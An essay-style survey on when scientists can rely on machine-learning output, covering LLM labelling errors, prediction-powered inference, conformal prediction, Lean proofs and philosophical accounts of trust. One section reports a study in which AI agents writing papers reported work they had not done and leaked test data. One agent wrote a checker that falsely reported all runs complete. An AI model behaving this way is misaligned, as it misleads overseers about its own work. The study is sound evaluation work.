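Many well-known findings in psychology also failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. One cause was that the original studies were too small to detect the effects reliably. Suppose the true effect is 1 and an experiment's standard error is also 1. An estimate has to reach about 2 to be statistically significant, so any significant result in the right direction is at least about twice the true effect.

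Machine-learning researchers produce a similar exaggeration when they try many models and report the best. Suppose a researcher tests 20 models on 200 examples, and each model is right 80% of the time. The scores will vary by about 2.8 points through luck, and if the models' errors are unrelated, the best score will average about 85%.

Hullman and colleagues find that psychology and machine learning share this freedom to make choices after seeing the results. A psychologist can drop outliers or redefine the outcome, and a machine-learning researcher can filter the data in ways that make the task easier. Researchers in both fields also rely too much on a standard safeguard: randomised experiments in psychology, and the split between training and test data in machine learning. They also tend to imply that a result holds well beyond the people or dataset studied without stating where it should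 stop holding, which makes the claim hard to refute.

Psychologists usually want to explain behaviour, and they interpret a few numbers in a small model. Machine-learning researchers want to predict, and many have believed that with a huge dataset and a high score, they don't need to think about how the data arose. Hullman and colleagues think machine learning is better placed than psychology to solve its problems through new methods, because the field already studies failures of learning, but only if researchers take the problems seriously.

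Machine-learning papers are often hard to reproduce. According to *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), a Chinese press report, an American company used AI agents in July 2026 to check all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, the agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight. Some papers had missing files or outdated software, and four depended on models that were no longer available. One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Some of the other failures may have been the agents' own, since failing to get code to run does not show that a result is wrong.

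### Text labels that change the conclusion

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label text, for example to mark which tweets present content moderation as a problem, and then test whether the labels differ between groups. As the simulated drug study showed, small labelling errors can distort such a comparison if they are more common in one group.

More data can make this worse. Suppose two parties each devote 20% of their posts to the economy, but a model labels 23% of one party's posts that way because it misreads some of that party's vocabulary. With 500 posts from each party, the false difference could easily be due to chance, but with 5,000 it is more than three times its standard error, and a researcher would report it as a clear finding.

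In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 language models do each one with five to seven differently worded prompts, producing 13 million labels. They wrote 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might test, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested every hypothesis twice, once with human labels and once with a model's, and counted the model's result as wrong if the conclusions differed.

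| Source of labels | Finds an effect that human labels do not | Misses an effect | Reverses an effect | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect, so it is half the sum of the other three columns. Random labels rarely produce a false effect because their errors are unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o's labels produced one three times as often, which suggests that many of its errors were related to the groups.

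One combination of model and prompt scored 93% on a standard measure of labelling accuracy, but conclusions drawn from its labels still had a 50% risk of being wrong. The risk varied by task, from 5% for spotting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models. Results near the usual significance threshold were the least reliable.

Those borderline cases make the headline figure look somewhat worse than it is. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's give 0.06, the result counts as an error even though the estimates may be almost the same. But Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier. The models are also old. Newer ones may do better, although within the Llama family, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk only from 37% to 32%.

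A dishonest researcher could exploit the variation in results between models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect, and for 68% of those with a real effect, at least one combination reversed it. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, false effects were still possible for 70% of the hypotheses with no real effect.

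Published machine-learning results fail to hold up both because models make errors that vary by group and because researchers often don't look for those errors. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using language models for labelling. Of the 85 that recommended it, 48 did not discuss validating the model.

### Papers written by AI agents

An AI agent can now carry out a whole study and write the paper. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested how far such papers can be trusted. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents attempted each follow-up. The agents received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit, and could return to their work up to five times.

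None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Ninety papers did not match their code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 reported work that the agent had not done. Leakage affected 23 papers, in which the agent had used the held-out data while developing its method.

The check was strict, because a paper failed if any item failed. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none. Requiring only 90% of the items would raise the first three to 13, nine and nine, but the other six would still have no passes, so strictness doesn't explain most of the failures.

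Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a checker that used the launcher's list instead of the plan, and the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete.

The AI judge that graded the papers, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent with the best results. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the scientists, who did not know which agent had written which paper. The two agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its goal. But the scientists were not asked about integrity, so their agreement with the judge doesn't directly confirm the figure of 114. When the judge graded 52 of the papers four times each, it gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them.

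These failures came mostly from the models. The instructions required every number to be traceable to a record, and the agents could have complied. The procedure also contributed, because nobody checked the work while it was under way. A scientist who asked for the missing runs might have saved some of the papers.

### Did AI find 872 errors in astrophysics?

In November 2026, a widely shared post by Casey Handmer announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) pointed out that most of that audit was a shallow screen for things like plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 errors came from only 659 papers that the model examined in detail.

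Durrett is a computer scientist, so he asked Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to check a few of the claims about papers Torrey knew. In the first, the model had flagged a statement that simulations matched observations, from a 2015 paper on how the chemical make-up of galaxies changes over time. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error. The model's proposed correction relied heavily on one calibration method that astronomers generally avoid. Torrey had no obvious reason to defend the 2015 paper, since he had co-written one of the papers listed as criticising it.

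Durrett concluded that many of the "errors" were mistakes by the model. His examples show that the list contains false alarms, but they can't show how many, because he chose only a few claims from papers he knew. Specialists could estimate the number by checking a random sample of the 872.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) includes a check of this kind for a tool built on GPT-5. Experts examined 316 possible mistakes the tool had flagged in AI papers and confirmed 83.2% of them. At that rate, about 146 of the 872 would be false alarms. The real number could be much higher, because the GPT-5 tool looked only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong equation, while the astrophysics list includes judgements about how well a simulation fits.

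Mathematics suits this work better, since a person can check a counterexample. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five papers, including one of his own, and he confirmed all five. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports a search for counterexamples in mathematics preprints. The search found major errors in 6% of 656 papers from before August 2026 and in 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September. The drop may mean that authors are already catching more errors before they post their work, but the 1.5% is only two papers.

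In the astrophysics case, the model made the mistakes, but people decided to announce them as errors. Asking specialists first would have removed at least some of them.

### What authors now have to report

Readers could not have found the leakage in the four civil-war papers from the text alone, so Kapoor and Narayanan proposed that authors fill in a "model info sheet" with 21 questions. Authors have to argue that the test data played no part in training, that every variable is legitimate to use and that the test cases represent the population the claim is about. The sheets would have exposed the errors in all four papers, but they are voluntary, and nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

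The REFORMS checklist, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, covers more of a study. Authors begin by stating the population their claim is about and why they used machine learning. For labelled text, Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report results from every combination they try.

Some conferences have begun to check papers themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that ICLR, a large AI conference, had hired the company GPTZero to look for invented references during peer review. GPTZero had already found 50 such references in papers under review at ICLR, and others in papers accepted by NeurIPS, another conference.

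Rules that depend on authors' disclosure are weaker. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), a post by a journal editor, discusses a study which estimated that over half of recent astronomy papers had help from a language model, while only a tiny fraction declared it. The estimate depends on a guess at how often certain words would have appeared without language models. But the editor's experience supports it, and he adds that authors who declare their use tend to understate it.

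## When can a scientist rely on a model's output?

A scientist who avoids leakage and reports every step still has to decide how much to rely on a model's output. That depends largely on whether anyone can check the output. A computer can check a formal proof completely, and a laboratory can test a proposed drug. But nobody can check every one of a million predicted protein structures, and a doctor may have to act on a diagnosis before anyone knows whether it is right.

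### Proofs that a computer can check

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in ordinary mathematical language and in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules.

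With a checker like this, an unreliable model does little harm. If only one in 100 of a model's attempted proofs is correct, it still has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 500 independent attempts, and the 495 or so wrong attempts waste only computing time. But if a less strict checker accepted every correct proof and also 1% of the wrong ones, it would accept about five of each, so about half the accepted proofs would be wrong.

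OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, describes ten results that an unreleased model found using about $2,000 of computation. The model then wrote a version of each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Without a Lean version, experts have to do the checking. In *Our First Proof submissions*, which presents attempts at ten research-level problems, OpenAI says correctness is hard to establish without expert review. When another of its models disproved a conjecture in geometry, OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the argument, and they wrote a companion paper explaining it.

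Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that for every number N, there are two primes larger than N that differ by 2. If someone translating it into Lean left out "larger than N", the primes 3 and 5 would satisfy the statement for every N, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of this trivial theorem.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company's review of the August release, found no skipped steps or extra axioms in the ten main files. It points out that a person still has to read each formal statement and compare it with the original conjecture. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, though the reader also has to check the definitions behind the statement.

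A correct proof may also teach its readers very little, so a scientist can rely on the theorem without knowing how to extend it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the written version of one result introduces its key idea deep in the paper as if it were obvious, and that the Lean proof gave him no understanding.

### Candidates that an experiment can test

Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrives at an idea from what justifies believing it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that nobody needs to understand a neural network used only to generate ideas, because the justification for those ideas comes from somewhere else.

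One example comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected that a knot's geometry was related to its signature, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Three of the measurements mattered most to its predictions, so mathematicians used those to form a conjecture. They found counterexamples to the first version, refined it and gave a proof that doesn't depend on the network.

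Duede's other example is a network that predicts where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. It scored 0.85 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while the existing theory scored 0.583. Researchers found three known physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede argues that the improved theory can be justified without relying on the network, because it fits basic physics and predicts aftershocks better than the old one. This protects the theory from the network's faults only if the theory is tested independently. If researchers tested both on the same data, a leak in those data could inflate both scores.

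*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes a similar case in medicine, in which researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Doctors could then test the drug on patients. It relieved symptoms, but it can also make patients more vulnerable to other viruses, such as herpes, which is especially dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

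Testing a model's suggestions shows which ones fail, but not which good candidates the model missed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 compounds would work against a disease. A model picks 200 for testing, and 60 of them work. The laboratory wastes time on 140 failures, but a 30% success rate looks excellent. The other 40 working compounds are among the 9,800 that nobody tested, so the results don't reveal them.

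The laboratory could test a random sample of the rejected compounds, but good ones are rare among them. A sample of 200 would have a 44% chance of containing none, and the laboratory would need to test about 700 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. How much these misses matter depends on the purpose. A company that needs one good drug may not mind them, but a biologist who concludes that a whole family of compounds is useless because the model never picked any could be badly wrong.

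### Predictions used as data

Scientists often use predictions in bulk, for example to estimate how common something is. They don't need every prediction to be right, but they do need to know how the errors affect the total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to correct such estimates using a small random sample of cases with known answers. For an average, the method gives

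estimate = average prediction on the N unlabelled cases + average of (true value − prediction) on the n labelled cases

variance = variance of the errors / n + variance of the predictions / N

Suppose an astronomer wants to know what share of galaxies have spiral arms. A model finds them in 40% of 100,000 images. Experts then label another 1,000 images chosen at random, and the model's share for these is three percentage points higher than the experts' share, so the corrected estimate is 37%.

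The uncertainty depends on both how many mistakes the model makes and how far they cancel out. Suppose the model wrongly reports spiral arms in 5% of the labelled images and misses them in 2%. The variance of the errors is 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03² ≈ 0.069, and the variance of the predictions is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The variance of the estimate is 0.069/1,000 + 0.24/100,000, which gives a standard error of about 0.85 percentage points.

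| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the predictions as true | 40% | 39.7% to 40.3% |
| Use only the 1,000 expert labels | 37% | 34.0% to 40.0% |
| Correct the predictions | 37% | 35.3% to 38.7% |

Treating the predictions as true gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is centered on the wrong value. With expert labels alone, the astronomer would need about 3,300 to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

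Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on real datasets where they already knew the answers. They hid most of the labels and counted how many they needed to reach a statistically significant result.

| Finding | Labels needed with corrected predictions | Labels needed without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain chemical changes to proteins are more common in disordered regions | 316 | 799 |
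| More than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| Median activity of a yeast gene is above a set level | 764 | 900 |
| The Amazon lost forest between 2000 and 2015 | 21 | 35 |

The first test used AlphaFold's predictions of which parts of a protein are disordered. Without correction, the estimate based on these predictions greatly overstated the relationship being studied. In every application, the interval based on uncorrected predictions did not contain the true value.

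A poor model can make the estimate less precise. If the galaxy model falsely detected spiral arms in 30% of the images and missed them in 27%, the average error would still be three points, but the corrected interval would be 37% ± 4.7 points, wider than the ± 3.0 from the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixed this by using the data to set the weight given to the predictions. If the model is useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the labels.

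The correction also requires that the labelled cases represent the unlabelled ones and that the model was not trained on those labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses the second condition. If the model had been trained on the 1,000 labelled galaxies, its errors would be smaller on them than on the others, and the correction would be too small. When a scientist compares two groups, as in the studies of political texts, she needs labelled cases from both.

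Rare, large errors can make the method fail. Suppose a model of flood damage is accurate except in one case in 10,000, where it misses $10 million of damage. The model's average is then $1,000 too low, but a random sample of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of including none of these errors. If it includes none, the usual confidence interval would be far too narrow. Rare errors matter much less when estimating a share, because an error in one case in 10,000 can change the share by at most 0.01 percentage points.

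### A range for a single prediction

Correcting an average doesn't identify which predictions are wrong. A chemist who needs the melting point of one new compound wants a range that probably contains it. Conformal prediction turns any model's past errors into such a range:

1. Set aside 99 compounds that the model did not train on and whose melting points are known.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each one and put the errors in order.
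3. Take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 12 °C.
4. If the model predicts 150 °C for the new compound, report a range of 138 °C to 162 °C.

The range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true value if the 100 compounds are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order. The new compound's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or the errors don't follow a bell curve, but an inaccurate model produces wide ranges. When the answer is a category, such as a diagnosis, the method gives a set of possible answers instead of a range.

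Compounds drawn at random from one source are exchangeable. But if the chemist searches a million compounds for the highest predicted melting point, the compound it finds is no longer typical. The search favours compounds whose melting points the model overestimates, so the true value may fall below the predicted range much more than 10% of the time. Exchangeability also fails when an adversary picks the inputs, or when a storm is stronger than any on record.

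Even with exchangeable cases, the 90% is an average over all cases. A method could cover every patient with the common form of a disease and none with an unusual form, and still reach 90% if the unusual form made up a tenth of cases. Doctors could calculate separate ranges for the unusual form, but they would need enough examples. With only ten, a 90% range has to be as wide as the largest error among them, and the method can't give a finite 95% range.

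### Uncertainty in a network's weights

Training a network returns one set of weights, but slightly different weights might fit the data about as well. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, estimate how much the network's predictions would vary across such weights.

They look for the directions in which moving the weights raises the training loss most sharply. A direction with curvature λ gets a variance of

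1 / (βλ + 1/s²)

Here s² is the variance assumed before seeing the data, and β sets how strongly the data influence the result. They draw many random sets of weights with these variances, run the network with each set, and use the spread of its answers as the range. They keep adding directions until the 90% ranges contain at least 90% of a set of held-out cases.

In standard Bayesian statistics, β grows with the number of training examples. Suppose λ and s² are both 1 and β is 100 for each training example. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation in that direction is only about 0.003, so the predictions hardly vary and the ranges are too narrow. Edeling and Coveney instead keep β fixed regardless of the number of examples. Here β stays at 100, so the standard deviation is about 0.1.

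Edeling and Coveney tested this on a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. Three directions were enough to reach the 90% target. With the standard scaling, 50 directions covered only about 60% of the held-out cases. They used the same 103 cases to choose the number of directions and to measure the coverage, so coverage on fresh cases could be lower.

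The results for a network that writes chemical formulas were less encouraging. It normally produced 8,692 valid formulas out of 10,000. Varying its weights in one direction reduced this to 6,863, and varying them in three directions reduced it to 4,435. Edeling and Coveney present this only as a test of how sensitive the network is. In *How Science Works*, Highfield (2026) notes that nobody has yet shown the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

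Highfield, who has written with Coveney, contrasts this with earlier work on CovidSim, a simulation that influenced Britain's response to the pandemic. Coveney's team ran it thousands of times with different plausible inputs. In one scenario, the average death toll was almost double that of the single run in an influential report. Experts could suggest plausible values because CovidSim's inputs, unlike a network's weights, have meanings, such as how long an infected person takes to become infectious.

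The method also tries only weights close to those that training found. If a network has learned to recognise cows by the grass behind them, networks with slightly different weights will probably do the same. They will give similar wrong answers for a cow on sand, so the range of answers will be narrow.

### Does a good record justify trust?

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a model's record of usually being right isn't enough to justify relying on a prediction that a scientist has no way to check. One reason is underspecification, and another is that a test set may miss extreme cases that are fairly common in the world. Nobody can read a network's weights as a set of rules and work out where those rules stop applying.

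Scientists trust some instruments they don't understand. Galileo improved his telescopes before anyone had an adequate theory of lenses. Duede argues that a telescope or a thermometer works through a stable physical process, so people can rely on it within the limits they have tested. A simulation doesn't work this way, but scientists know the equations it solves. They also trust experts, because experts can give reasons that others can examine. A neural network has no stable physical link to what it measures and can't give reasons that others can assess.

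Adversarial examples support Duede's distinction. A thermometer that is accurate at 20 °C and 21 °C will almost certainly be accurate at 20.5 °C. But a network can classify one photograph correctly and misclassify another that looks identical, so its accuracy at many tested points is weaker evidence of accuracy between them than it would be for a thermometer.

Duede still thinks scientists can have good reasons to rely on networks, and he expects those reasons to come from observing and experimenting on the networks themselves. The tests that ruined a protein's binding pocket are a good example, because they revealed a limit that AlphaFold 3's excellent record did not show.

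Durán gives more weight to a good record, which he judges by more than accuracy. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defended "computational reliabilism" for computer simulations. On this view, a scientist is justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can see how. Evidence of reliability comes from checking the program and its results, testing whether the results hold up when the assumptions change, the history of similar methods, and expert judgement. Durán later extended the view to machine learning and included scrutiny by the wider scientific community as evidence.

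Durán's account explains why a high test score can give scientists no grounds for relying on a model's output. In 2016 two computer scientists reported that a network could tell criminals from non-criminals in identity photographs with about 95% accuracy. Durán argues that they had no grounds for believing that any particular person was a criminal, because the network had no connection to any accepted theory of crime. Retraining the network and changing its design left its accuracy high but did not provide those grounds.

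### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that a single terrible mistake can be reason enough to stop trusting a system, even if its success rate hardly changes. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) accepts this as a serious challenge and proposes different responses depending on what caused the mistake.

If the error might be a fluke, scientists should run the system again under similar conditions. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic. If conditions have changed, they should suspend trust in the system only under the new conditions. For example, a face-recognition system that fails on people wearing masks may still work on uncovered faces. If they judged the system's reliability by the wrong evidence, they should switch to better evidence when it becomes available.

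Sometimes nobody knows that a check is missing. NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán proposes that people scrutinize outputs more closely, for example by checking a patient's medical history before acting on an alarming score.

Most of these responses apply only after someone has noticed the error. KataGo's outstanding record, for example, gave no hint of its weakness. Durán's account could have justified caution if it had required a search for such weaknesses and that search had found one. Duede's warning about good records fits this case better, though someone who heeded it still wouldn't have known to look for loops.

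Some hidden errors can be checked for completely. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because its software converted a number to a format too small to hold it. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked. Durán notes that formal verification would have caught the fault. Engineers could have checked for it this way because they could state exactly that the number must fit the format, but nobody can write such an exact rule for recognising a tumour.

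Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists rely on one another's work by trusting people who can take responsibility for it. A model can't take responsibility, and Koskinen calls reliance on it blind because nobody can fully see how it works. A researcher can take responsibility for using a model, but this helps others only if she can say which checks she made and where they stop applying.

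### Patterns that may be artefacts

Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can use patterns in pictures that are too faint for people to see. If scientific data contain similar patterns, researchers have to decide whether to rely on them. Buckner (2020) argues in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* that some of these patterns may be artefacts, rather than random noise or real properties of the thing under study. Artefacts are regular patterns that arise from the way an instrument interacts with the world.

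Artefacts can carry useful information. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. A listener who thinks the horn changed will be wrong, but one who understands the Doppler effect can use the drop to work out the train's speed.

A mathematical example is closer to what a network does. When you add smooth waves together to reproduce a sudden jump in a signal, the total overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. Buckner suggests that the overshoot might help separate the phases of each beat in a heartbeat recording, but that using its height to set a pacemaker could cause serious mistakes.

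Past success doesn't show whether a pattern is safe to use. Buckner recalls a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain date or blue after it. Until that date, every green emerald is also grue, so the observations support both descriptions equally well. Similarly, a pattern produced by one hospital's scanner could predict a diagnosis as well as a real sign of disease in every test at that hospital. Their predictions would differ only when the hospital bought a new scanner.

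Buckner wants researchers to classify these patterns and find out which network designs produce them. Researchers have already done this with the faint checkerboard that early image generators left in their pictures, which they traced to the way the networks enlarged images and found ways to reduce. Buckner also recommends triangulation, which means asking the same question with several methods and trusting a pattern more if it appears in all of them.

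Triangulation is weak evidence if all the methods are neural networks. Attacks that work on one network often work on networks of different designs, and all four co-folding models made similar mistakes with ATP. Buckner acknowledges that researchers may not know which features of a network to vary. A better test is to compare the model's output with the result of a method that fails for different reasons, such as the physical simulation in the ATP study or a measurement from another instrument.
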